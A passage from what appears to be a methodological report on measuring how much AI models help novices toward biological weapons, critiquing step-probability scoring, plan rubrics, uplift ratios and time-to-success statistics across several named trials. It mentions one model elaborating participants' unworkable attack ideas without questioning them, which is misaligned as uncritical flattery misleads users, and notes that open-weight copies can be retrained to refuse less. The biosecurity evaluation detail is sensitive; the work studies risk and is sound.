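People who estimate the probability of each step by judgement can also forget to condition it on success at the earlier steps. *The multiple stage fallacy* discusses the forecaster Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016. After Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance of winning at 74%. Passing the early stages was evidence that he was a stronger candidate than the forecast had assumed. Similarly, someone who has completed five difficult laboratory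 steps is probably better than an average novice at the sixth.

Research on AI agents suggests that the errors can matter in practice. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) examined a method that splits a task into milestones and combines their success rates. The method underestimated the agents' true success on many real-world tasks. This result may not carry over to novices in a laboratory, but it is a reason not to treat a product of step probabilities as a cautious estimate of risk.

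### Milestones and furthest step reached

The Active Site trial had so few completions that comparing completions alone discards most of the data. Someone who never started a task and someone who failed at its last step both count as failures.

A milestone is an intermediate mark that researchers set for a task. In cell culture, for example, participants had to keep cells growing through three rounds to succeed, but through only one to reach the milestone. The percentages that Hong and colleagues report correspond to these counts, from 76 people with the internet only and 77 with AI:

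| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with AI | Success, internet only | Success, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 | 58 | 42 | 53 |
| Molecular cloning | 18 | 22 | 14 | 12 |
| Virus production | 10 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 14 | 5 | 8 |

More people in the AI group than in the control group reached the milestone in three of the four tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In virus production, more people in the AI group succeeded than reached the milestone. Success and the milestone were based on different properties of the sample, and the researchers had lowered the threshold for success after the trial. People can therefore sometimes succeed at a task without reaching its milestone.

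Milestones also came fairly late in each task, so a participant who had made a good start counted the same as one who had made none. To measure progress more finely, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks into 22 steps, from reporting a start, through requesting the correct materials, to final success, and recorded the furthest step each participant reached. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. The exception was the final step of cloning.

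That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. If they were separate coin tosses, a result of 21 or more out of 22 would happen by chance about once in 180,000 attempts. But anyone who reaches step five has also passed steps one to four, so an early lead in a task tends to persist. If one early lead in each task explained all the later ones, there would be only four comparisons, and AI would win all four by chance one time in 16. Even those four would not be fully independent, because the same people did all four tasks.

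Ordinal regression handles the overlap between steps better, because each participant contributes one result per task, the furthest step reached. The method treats the steps as ordered but doesn't assume that they are equally far apart. The version in the trial, called a proportional-odds model, can be written for each step j as:

log odds of reaching at least step j = aⱼ + b × (1 with AI, 0 without)

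The value aⱼ describes how hard it is to reach step j, and b describes the effect of AI. The odds ratio is eᵇ, which the model assumes is the same at every step. If 50% of people reach an early step without AI and 10% finish, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise these figures to 60% and 14.3%.

Hong and colleagues fitted a separate Bayesian model to each task. Given the data and each model's assumptions, the posterior probability that AI had a positive effect (an odds ratio above 1) ranged from 80.9% to 96.4%. At the lower end, there is almost a one in five chance that AI didn't help or made performance worse. These probabilities don't measure the size of the effect.

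The assumption that all steps share one odds ratio is also doubtful for cloning. The counts in the table give an odds ratio of about 1.29 for reaching the milestone and 0.82 for finishing. Chance could explain the difference. But if AI really helped people early on and not at the end, a single odds ratio would combine the two effects and suggest a benefit at the last step that didn't exist.

### Does progress predict success?

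Hong and colleagues argue that partial progress matters because people who reach later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually. Many participants got stuck at the beginning, when they had to find an approach and identify materials, and AI seems to have helped with that. The trial also stopped after eight weeks, and participants could not start the RNA task until session 23 of 39. Some of the 14 people in the AI group who reached the RNA milestone might have finished with another month, which an attacker with no fixed deadline could take.

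A low completion rate can also hide ability at the later steps. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on computer security tasks, found that one model seemed weak at a late skill largely because it did not get far enough to use it. If the same is true of novices, AI that gets more of them past the early steps could increase completions without improving anyone's performance at the later ones.

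That argument assumes that the additional people who reach the later steps pass them about as often as the others do. The assumption held up well in cell culture, where 91% of those who reached the milestone in the AI group went on to succeed, compared with 86% in the internet-only group. It held up less well in cloning, where the figures were 55% with AI and 78% without, and in RNA measurement, where they were 57% and 71%. AI may have helped weaker participants reach a milestone they would otherwise have missed, or its advice may have been less useful at the end. For those two tasks, multiplying the AI group's milestone rate by the internet-only group's finishing rate would have predicted too many successes. However, the numbers are small, and a few different outcomes would change these percentages considerably.

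Some of the 22 steps are also weak evidence of ability. The first is a participant's own report of having started, and in three of the tasks participants get credit for requesting materials, even the wrong ones. Chatbots could make people quicker to start without making them better at the work.

Robotics research shows that partial success can be much more common than complete success. *HeLM* (2026) scores robots both on the parts of a task and on strict completion of the whole. The baseline methods achieved partial success but fell to nearly zero on most tasks under the strict score, because the robots did things in the wrong order or failed to stop when they had finished. Novices make different mistakes from robots, but they can also complete many parts of a task and still produce nothing usable.

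The step-by-step results are therefore fairly good evidence that AI helped novices make progress, but much weaker evidence that it would lead to more completed projects. A longer trial could directly test whether partial progress predicts completion by counting how many people who reached a milestone by week eight later finished, with and without AI.

### MOCET's calculation of success

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, apply the multiplication of steps to instructions written by an AI model, without human participants. They split the instructions into steps and treat each step as a trial that either passes or fails. The product of the step probabilities is the estimated chance that someone following the instructions would succeed. "Monte Carlo" refers to simulating many random attempts. For the chance of success alone, this gives the same answer as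 the multiplication, apart from sampling error, but it also lets them weight each success by the harm it would cause.

The method estimates each step's probability of success from examples with similar descriptions. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The method then finds the 20 closest examples in a set with known outcomes and uses their success rate. If 14 of the 20 succeeded, the step gets a probability of 70%.

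Kim and Potluri describe the ideal examples as steps that people have carried out, but they validated the method on questions from academic and technical benchmarks. Its predicted accuracy was significantly higher for questions that a model had answered correctly than for those it had answered wrongly, so the method can to some degree tell which questions a model is more likely to get right. Multiplying the probabilities of steps also requires that steps rated at 70% succeed about 70% of the time. It further requires evidence that a method that predicts benchmark answers can predict laboratory work, which the validation did not include.

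The paper claims that a 10% deviation in step probabilities causes only about a 1% error in the final score. This applies when the steps vary around a correctly estimated average, because high and low values then largely cancel. Errors in the average don't cancel, so if the method rates each of ten steps 10% too high, the product is about 2.6 times what it should be.

The score also depends on how many steps the model divides its instructions into. Ten steps at 90% each give a 35% chance of success, and 20 steps at 90% give 12%. Unless the step probabilities rise to compensate, a model that explains the same work in more detail will appear less dangerous, even though a novice would probably find its instructions more useful.

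Kim and Potluri used MOCET to score instructions for two weapons from a small open model with reduced safeguards, and asked two annotators with PhD-level training to estimate the chance of success. MOCET gave 1.18% for one weapon and the annotators gave 16.5%. For the other, MOCET gave 0.82% and the annotators 0.5%. The fourteenfold disagreement in one of two cases makes it hard to see the comparison as indirect support for the method, as the paper does. The annotators could also be wrong, since nobody had tested the instructions.

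Kim and Potluri acknowledge that their method assumes an attacker who can't check facts, asks no follow-up questions and doesn't choose the best of several answers. It also assumes that correct information is enough to estimate the risk. They recommend treating the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but argue that it is still reliable for comparing safety measures because it rises whenever a step becomes more likely to succeed. That would hold if the errors in the step probabilities stayed the same from one comparison to the next, which the validation didn't test. The case study doesn't measure uplift, because it has no score for instructions the same person could have found without AI.

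## Scores for written plans

Kim and Potluri scored instructions that an AI model had written without a user. In a graded-plan study, people spend hours or days writing the plans themselves, some with AI and some without. Experts then grade the plans, and researchers report uplift as the difference or ratio between the groups' mean scores.

### How experts mark a plan

Experts usually mark each plan against a rubric, a list of elements that a workable plan should contain, with points for each. Ideally they do not know which group wrote which plan, because an expert who expects AI to help might mark the AI group more generously. Removing names may not be enough to hide the group if the expert can recognise a chatbot's style.

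The AI company Reflection describes one such rubric in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has 14 elements, each marked pass or fail and weighted by importance. These make up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depends on how far the plan gets through the required sequence of stages. Suppose two plans each earn half of the weighted points, but the first gets half the sequence right before failing and the second fails at the first stage. If the sequence mark counts only the stages before the first failure, the first plan scores 50% and the second 40%. Nemesys Insights, which built the rubric, left out several key elements to avoid helping attackers, so a plan could earn full marks and still lack something essential.

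Some rubrics also count critical failures, errors that would each ruin the project. The rubric Anthropic uses for virology protocols has 96 points and includes 18 possible critical failures.

Experts can also judge directly whether a plan would work. For its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked specialists to rate feasibility from 0, for fundamental errors across several steps, to 3, for a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes. These ratings are closer to the outcome that matters, but they only rank plans. A plan rated 2 isn't necessarily twice as likely to work as a plan rated 1, so a ratio of mean ratings has no clear meaning.

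Every method depends on the experts marking consistently. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on safety tests, Anthropic considered the scores on one set of bioweapons questions unreliable because people had marked the answers by hand. Experts also mark the plans in Anthropic's uplift trials.

### Why twice the points can mean no more successes

AI can double people's scores on written plans without giving anyone a plan that could succeed. For example, a rubric might have ten elements worth 10 points each, all of which a plan needs in order to work. If people without AI get two elements right and people with AI get four, the score rises from 20% to 40%.

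Write xᵢ = 1 if a plan gets element i right and xᵢ = 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the points for that element. Then:

Score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Workable = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

One missing element lowers the sum by a few points but reduces the product to zero. A ratio of scores can therefore greatly overstate the change in the chance of success, or understate it. For example, if AI helps people get all ten required elements right instead of nine, the score rises by a factor of only 1.11, while the share of workable plans rises from zero to 100%.

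Mean scores also don't show how the points are distributed. If ten people all score 50%, none has a workable plan. If five score 100% and five score zero, the mean is the same, but half the plans are workable. To estimate the chance of success, researchers need to know how many individual plans have no critical failure, and even those plans might fail in practice.

### RAND's red-team study

One of the early graded-plan studies found no clear benefit from AI. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND asked 36 people with varied backgrounds to play attackers planning a biological attack. They worked in teams of three for up to seven weeks, with a limit of 80 hours per person. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts judged how viable the plans were.

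On average, teams with one of the models scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each team produced one plan, so the 36 participants supplied only 12 plans to compare, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The participants also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the study could not show how much help the 2023 models might have given without their safeguards.

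Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts the company's positive results with those of a 2023 experiment of similar design, evidently RAND's, and attributes the difference to better models. Better models probably explain much of it, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards and used different participants, tasks and rubrics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better models.

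### Anthropic's trial of acquisition plans

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. That trial is in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison did not list OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4.

Anthropic hired outside participants and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans.

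| Group | Mean score | Difference from control | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

All participants made critical errors. Anthropic therefore measured a large improvement in plans that would still have failed as written.

Two decimal places also overstate the precision of the ratios. If the margins in the table are standard deviations and each group had nine people, an approximate 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio is 1.7 to 3.6. If the margins are 95% intervals for the means, it is 1.4 to 4.4. The improvement seems unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the data are consistent with both a modest ratio and a very large one.

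### Moving the zero and reaching the ceiling

Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio changes when everyone receives the same number of extra points. In the Opus 4 result, the mean scores were 25% and 63%, or 25 and 63 points out of 100, a ratio of 2.5. If 15 of those points were for basic facts that every participant found, leaving those facts out of Deloitte's rubric would have made the means 10 and 48 out of 85, a ratio of 4.8. Adding 20 points for other facts that everyone found would instead have made them 45 and 83 out of 120, a ratio of 1.8. The plans and the 38-point gap are the same in all three cases.

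The difference in points is therefore more stable than the ratio when easy items are added or removed, though it still depends on how many points each element is worth. Revising a rubric can also make older results hard to compare with newer ones. Anthropic had run the same trial for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the ratio of 1.53 that it reports for that model comes from Deloitte's updated rubric, so readers can't safely compare it with a ratio from the rubric's previous version.

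The maximum score also limits the ratio. With a control mean of 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4, so the trial could not have reached the ratio of 5 that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The maximum can also hide progress between models, because once people with one model write plans that earn full marks, people with a better model can't score higher, even if their plans are clearer or more likely to work.

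### Virology protocols by trained biologists

Anthropic reported a different trial for Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025. In this trial, people with PhD-level training wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Anthropic also reported results on this task for two earlier models. The table gives the scores as percentages, with control scores and differences calculated from the published scores and ratios.

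| Model | Mean score with AI | Implied control score | Difference | Ratio | Mean critical failures with AI, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 30.5% | 9.8 points | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 27.4% | 22.4 points | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 33.9% | 32.9 points | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Opus 4 has a ratio of 1.82 here and 2.53 in the trial of acquisition plans. The two figures concern different people, tasks and rubrics. Comparing 2.53 for Opus 4 with 1.97 for Opus 4.5 would suggest that the newer model helped less, but it had the higher ratio on the task that both models shared.

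Even within the virology task, the comparison isn't exact. Everyone in the Opus 4.5 trial, including the control group, had four days, while participants in the Opus 4 trial had two. The control group did better with more time, so Anthropic compared each AI group with the control group from its own trial. If it had compared the Opus 4.5 group with the Opus 4 control group, the ratio would have been about 2.4 instead of 1.97, because the effect of the extra time would have counted as uplift.

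The choice between a ratio and a difference also affects the apparent trend. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio grew by only 8%, while the difference grew by nearly half. Participants may have gained more because of the newer model, the extra time they had to use it, or both.

In 2026, Anthropic ran the virology task again for Claude Mythos Preview. The participants were PhD-level biologists without experience in bioweapons or biodefence. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Everyone had 16 working hours over three days.

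The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic found that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, but no participant produced a complete one. All but two protocols had at least four critical failures. The best had two, the same as the best from the Opus 4.6 group.

The counts do not always fall with newer models. The Mythos Preview card gives the earlier Opus 4.5 group an average of 5.6 critical failures, while the Opus 4.5 card gives 5.8. Both are lower than the 6.6 for Opus 4.6, a newer model. The Opus 4.5 group had the same 16 hours of work but an extra day to finish, and each group had only ten people. A difference of one failure between trials is therefore weak evidence that one model is more helpful than another.

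Average failure counts alone don't show how much closer Mythos Preview brought people to a workable protocol. If each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent of the others, an average of 6.6 would give a 0.03% chance of a protocol with no failures, and an average of 4.3 would give a 0.7% chance. About a third fewer failures would then make a flawless protocol 27 times as likely. But if every participant missed the same difficult step, the chance would be zero in both groups. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to publish which failures occurred together, or at least how many participants made each one.

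Anthropic also had the model complete the task five times as an agent, with additional tools and no human participant. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by people using the same model. Five runs are too few to show that the agent was better, but there is little sign that the biologists improved on what it could do alone. When people add little to a model's work, a human trial may largely measure how well they copy and organise it.

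### Judging uplift without a control group

In its second trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists the model and, again, up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological event. External experts judged how much the model had helped and whether the plan could work. "Uplift" here therefore meant an expert's opinion about a single plan, and the trial had no internet-only group to check that opinion against.

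The graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and thought the results were consistent with those of earlier models. They also noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Such a plan could score highly on a rubric that gives points for detail, which is a good reason to ask experts about feasibility separately.

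This trial avoids a meaningless ratio, but the experts have to imagine what each participant would have written without the model. They might credit the model with ideas the participant already had, or miss its influence on a plan the participant had thoroughly rewritten.

### Reflection's comparison of two open models

In November 2026, Reflection published a trial of Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify). Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available, so it compared Beam with Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and did not include a group without AI.

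Twenty people with no scientific education and no degree above undergraduate level each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Beam and ten could use only Kimi K3, and none knew which model they had. An expert scored the plans with the 14-element rubric.

| Group | Mean score | Median score | Participants who scored zero | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
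| Beam | 0.4 | 0 | 9 of 10 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 56 |

Only one person in the Beam group scored any points, so that group's highest score can be calculated from its mean. The Kimi K3 group's mean was 16.5 times the Beam group's, but one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Without that person, the Kimi group's mean would be about 1.1 and the ratio about 2.8. Even if the two models were equally helpful, random assignment would have put that participant in the Kimi group half of the time. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant.

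An open-model baseline helps show how much risk a release would add. If attackers can already download Kimi K3, and Beam gives them no more help, releasing Beam may add little risk, but both models could still make an attack much easier. Comparing each release only with the latest open model also creates the "boiling frog" problem, where risk builds up through increases that each look small. Anthropic instead aims to measure uplift relative to the tools of 2023.

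*Beam Model Technical Report* nevertheless concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The low scores partly support this. Since nobody can score below zero, the mean benefit of Kimi K3 over any other set of tools could not have exceeded 6.6 points in this sample, and the median benefit could not have exceeded zero. But the relative uplift is unknown, because a group with only the internet might have averaged 6 points or zero. One participant scored 56, and without a control group Reflection can't tell whether that person would have done nearly as well without the model. Attackers may also resemble an unusually successful participant more than the median one.

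Refusals may also have lowered Beam's mean. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Beam slightly outscored Kimi K3 on tests of virology and human pathogens, so its users' low scores may not reflect a lack of knowledge in the model. The effect of refusals matters more for an open-weight model than for one available only through a company's servers, because users can retrain a downloaded copy to refuse less.

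### What plan scores can rule out

The most common objection to graded-plan studies is that writing a protocol requires none of the manual skill, materials or persistence needed to carry it out. Anthropic agrees that such trials are much weaker proxies than real-world work. The Active Site results support the objection: the AI group had access to Claude Opus 4, the model that raised plan scores by a factor of 2.53, but completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than the internet-only group. The trials used different people and tasks, so they don't directly test whether better plans lead to better laboratory work, but they give strong reason not to assume it.

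In a 2024 pilot, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. If novices can often manage the manual work, planning may be a larger part of the difficulty, and plan scores may be more informative than critics think. However, the pilot was too small and its tasks too basic to settle the question, and few participants completed Active Site's longer sequence.

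Defenders of graded plans can reply that these trials are fast and safe. Reflection's trial took participants five hours and Anthropic's took a few days, while Active Site's took eight weeks. Nobody handles dangerous material, although the plans and rubrics can be sensitive. Because an attacker needs correct instructions as well as manual skill, consistently poor plans can be good evidence that a model does not yet provide enough help. By this reasoning, plan trials are better for ruling out dangerous uplift than for proving it exists.

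I find this reply convincing only when the trial gives people a fair chance to succeed.

If 17 of 20 people score zero on a five-hour test, the result can show that novices made little progress in that time, but not what they would manage in a month. Safeguards can also make results falsely reassuring, as refusals may have done in RAND's study. If nobody in a small group writes a flawless protocol, that may also be due to chance.

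Critical failures are also less final in a laboratory than on paper. An expert marks a written protocol once, but someone following it may notice that a step has failed, ask the model why and try again. So a group whose plans all contain critical failures could still include people who would eventually succeed. This matters most when plans have one or two critical failures left, and much less when they have nine or ten.

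As models improve, fewer trials will produce plans poor enough to rule anything out, and conclusions will depend more on the judgement of a few experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later Anthropic model, agrees with the company that the model probably can't replace the rare expertise needed for novel weapons. But it criticises the company's reliance on subjective ratings from a small number of specialists, possibly fewer than ten in some evaluations and only three for chemical weapons. It recommends recruiting more experts and developing automated tests of the hardest steps, because detailed human grading may become too slow to keep up with new models. Without human participants, however, automated tests could not measure uplift directly.

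## Time, attempts and money

Someone working in a laboratory can keep trying until they succeed or run out of time, money or patience. AI can therefore help by making success faster or cheaper, even for people who would eventually have succeeded without it. Chan and colleagues include both speed and a reduced need for expertise in their definition of uplift. But speed is hard to measure because many study participants never finish, so nobody knows how long they would have taken.

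### Measuring time when many people never finish

Averaging only over the people who finished can make AI seem to hinder people when it helps them. In this invented eight-week trial, each row compares two people of equal skill.

| Pair | Weeks to success, internet only | Weeks to success, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Not finished | 6 |
| 4 | Not finished | 7 |
| 5 | Not finished | Not finished |

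Four of the five people with AI did better than their counterparts without it, but those who finished took longer on average with AI (4.25 weeks) than without it (3 weeks). The average was higher because AI enabled two slower people to finish, while similar people in the control group did not finish and so were not counted in its average.

Statisticians call a participant's time censored if the trial ends before they succeed. Researchers know only that each censored time is longer than eight weeks. They can still include these participants by plotting a cumulative success curve, which shows the share of each group that has succeeded by each point in the trial. By week 3, 20% of the group without AI and 40% of the group with AI have succeeded. By week 8, the shares are 40% and 80%.

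People who leave early are also censored, and the Kaplan-Meier method allows for them. Each time someone succeeds, the method divides the number of successes, d, by the number of people still trying, n:

Share successful by time t = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …, for all successes up to t

Suppose the third person in the internet-only group had left after week 3. One of five people succeeded in week 2, and one of the three still trying succeeded in week 4. The estimated success rate is then 1 − 4/5 × 2/3, or 47%, instead of 40%. The estimate assumes that people who leave would have done as well as those who stay, so it is too high if people leave because they are struggling.

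Researchers can compare two curves by their restricted mean times, the average time without success up to a fixed horizon. With a horizon of eight weeks, anyone who has not finished by then counts as 8. In the example, the restricted mean is (2 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 8)/5 = 6 weeks without AI and (1 + 3 + 6 + 7 + 8)/5 = 5 weeks with it, so AI saved an average of one week per person. The saving depends on the horizon. With a horizon of four weeks, the means are 3.6 and 3.2 weeks, and the saving is only 0.4 weeks.

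Another summary is the hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet succeeded do so, and the hazard ratio is the hazard with AI divided by the hazard without it. If the ratio stays at h throughout, then:

Success with AI by time t = 1 − (1 − success without AI by time t)ʰ

A hazard ratio of 2 would raise a success rate of 40% to 64%, and a rate of 90% to 99%. A single ratio can be misleading if AI helps people start quickly but doesn't help them finish, because the true ratio then changes during the trial.

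### Six days saved on cell culture

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports restricted means, in calendar days, for the Active Site trial. The horizons differ because some tasks opened later than others.

| Outcome | Horizon | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference (95% interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 53.0 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 0.1 (−1.3 to 1.5) | 0.88 |
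| Micropipetting | 53.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | −3.3 (−10.2 to 3.7) | 0.36 |
| Cell culture | 53.2 | 39.3 | 33.3 | −6.0 (−11.1 to −1.0) | 0.02 |
| Molecular cloning | 44.4 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 0.4 (−1.5 to 2.3) | 0.68 |
| Virus production | 39.4 | 37.0 | 35.6 | −1.4 (−4.0 to 1.2) | 0.29 |
| RNA measurement | 23.4 | 22.9 | 22.1 | −0.8 (−1.9 to 0.3) | 0.18 |

Hong and colleagues write that success in cell culture came "approximately six days earlier". Participants came in for four hours on weekdays, so six calendar days are about four sessions, or 16 hours in the laboratory. A restricted mean falls both when more people finish and when finishers are quicker, so the six days combine the two effects. By a rough calculation from the final success rates, about 3.4 days come from additional finishers and 2.6 days from earlier finishing.

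The saving looks much bigger when measured by the median. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet-only group by day 45, a gap of fourteen days. Both this figure and the six-day figure are correct, but the median depends on where each curve crosses 50%. The fourteen-day gap is also very imprecise, because the 95% interval for the internet-only median starts at day 35 and has no upper limit.

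The time analysis also treats dropouts differently from the main comparison of success rates, which counted them as failures and found no significant difference for cell culture. For the time comparison, Hong and colleagues censored dropouts. Censoring estimates how long people would have taken if nobody had left, provided that those who left resembled those who stayed. The researchers had also labelled the time comparisons exploratory. If AI had no effect on any of the six outcomes in the table, and the tests were independent, there would still be about an 11% chance of at least one P-value of 0.02 or lower.

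For micropipetting, the result depends on the choice of test. The median time fell from 3.1 to 2.0 days with AI, and a log-rank test, which compares the groups each time someone succeeds, gave a one-sided P-value of 0.016. But the restricted means did not differ significantly. Most people who succeeded did so within days, when the AI group was ahead. The restricted mean, however, also gives heavy weight to the roughly one-fifth of participants who never succeeded, each of whom could contribute up to 53 days. AI seems to have helped people pass this task sooner, but the trial gives little evidence that it reduced the average delay over the whole eight weeks.

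For the core sequence, the interval of −1.3 to 1.5 days is narrow because so few people finished that the restricted mean could hardly move. The internet-only group's mean was only 1.1 days below the horizon. If AI had doubled the number of completions without changing their timing, the mean would have fallen by about another 1.1 days. That change is inside the interval, so the result is compatible with a doubling of the success rate.

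Hong and colleagues treat time to completion as a sign of efficiency across the whole workflow rather than speed on any one task, because participants could work on several tasks in parallel. Someone who spent two weeks on cloning before starting cell culture would have a slow time for cell culture, however efficiently they did it. AI could also have changed the order in which people did the tasks or how they divided their attention. The workflow also leaves out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could take an attacker much longer than six days.

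Participants' impressions can't replace these measurements. When Hong and colleagues surveyed participants about success, speed and attempts, the AI group became less confident between weeks 2 and 8 that chatbots were helping, while the control group became more confident that chatbots would have helped. For one set of difficult questions, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compares how long participants took with how long they guessed they would have needed in the other group. Such comparisons can show whether people misjudge the time AI saves them, but these guesses are no substitute for times measured in a control group.

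### Time estimates from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has suggested much larger time savings for work done at a computer. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that AI-assisted design of plasmids, small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering, "might now be streamlined from weeks to days". AISI attributes this mainly to AI agents' ability to search databases, combine what they find and use specialised software. It also says that models can write a detailed laboratory protocol within seconds, where a human expert needs several hours.

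Neither statement comes from a published comparison of people working with and without AI. The word "might" matters because AISI found that models still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. The protocol comparison sets the time a model takes to produce text against the time an expert takes to write it, and leaves out the time a user would spend prompting the model and checking and correcting its output. Comparing times is also only informative if the protocols are of similar quality, since an expert could write a bad one in seconds.

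In a controlled comparison reported by AISI, the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for a group using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Readers can't convert this into absolute uplift without the success rates. It would mean a rise from 10% to 34%, for example, or from 50% to 82%. The odds ratio can't be converted into time saved either.

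In its internal laboratory studies, AISI found that novices with a language model could succeed at difficult tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. That correlation could reflect persistence as well as help from AI, and it did not clearly appear in the Active Site trial. AISI plans to release more laboratory results and to measure AI's effect on the pace of research, which could provide the missing time comparison.

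### From the chance of success to the number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts needed is 1/p. To see why, call that number E. Everyone makes at least one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and they are back where they started. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

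P(success within n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If AI raises the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 7%, the expected number of attempts needed for one success falls from 20 to about 14. The effect on the overall chance of success depends on how many attempts people can make.

| Attempts allowed | Success without AI | Success with AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 7.0% | 2.0 points | 1.40 |
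| 10 | 40.1% | 51.6% | 11.5 points | 1.29 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 76.6% | 12.4 points | 1.19 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 97.3% | 5.0 points | 1.05 |

Relative uplift shrinks with every additional attempt, because people without AI get more chances to catch up, while absolute uplift grows at first and then shrinks. Trials that allow one attempt and trials that allow fifty could therefore produce very different estimates of uplift for the same AI system. The Active Site trial allowed unlimited attempts within eight weeks, so its success rates include some of this catching up.

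Counting attempts only among people who succeed creates the same problem as averaging their times. If everyone in the example must stop after ten attempts, those who succeed without AI need an average of 5.1 attempts and those who succeed with it need 4.9. Both averages leave out the people who would have needed more than ten attempts, so they are almost equal even though the true expected numbers are 20 and 14.

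Hong and colleagues' attempt counts seem to cover only participants who succeeded, since they give the median number of attempts "to succeed". For cell culture, the median was 4 in the internet-only group and 3 in the AI group, and for micropipetting it was 8 and 5. For the three hardest tasks, cloning, virus production and RNA measurement, it was 2 in both groups. The researchers highlight the reduction for cell culture and report no significant differences in attempts for the other tasks or the core sequence. The equal medians for the hardest tasks are weak evidence that AI made no difference, because fewer than one in five participants succeeded at each. Participants could also submit several samples at once, so an attempt was not a fixed amount of work.

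### When failures share a cause

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that earlier failures don't change the chance of success on the next attempt. But someone who has misunderstood the task will fail repeatedly for the same reason. Suppose half of all people misunderstand the task and can never succeed, while the other half have a 10% chance per attempt. The average chance on the first attempt is still 5%, but the chance of success within ten attempts is 33%, not the 40% the formula gives, and it never exceeds 50% however many attempts are made. The average number of attempts needed is infinite, since half of the people would never succeed.

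Uplift after many attempts depends on how AI helps. Suppose that without AI, 50% of people understand a task well enough to succeed, with a 10% chance on each attempt, and the rest always fail. The overall chance of success is then 5% on the first attempt and 33% after ten attempts. If AI corrects some of the misunderstandings, so that 70% of people can succeed, these chances rise to 7% and 46%, a relative uplift of 1.4 in both cases. If AI instead raises the chance per attempt from 10% to 14% for people who already understand the task, success on the first attempt also rises to 7%, but success after ten attempts rises only to 39%, a relative uplift of 1.2. A study that measured only first attempts could not distinguish these two kinds of help, although correcting misunderstandings matters more to someone who can keep trying.

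AI can also cause repeated attempts to fail for the same reason. If a chatbot recommends the wrong DNA fragments, as the models in the Active Site trial often did, repeating the procedure perfectly won't help. But people can learn from failure, and if their chance of success rises with each attempt, the formula underestimates how much additional attempts help.

### Second attempts at Los Alamos

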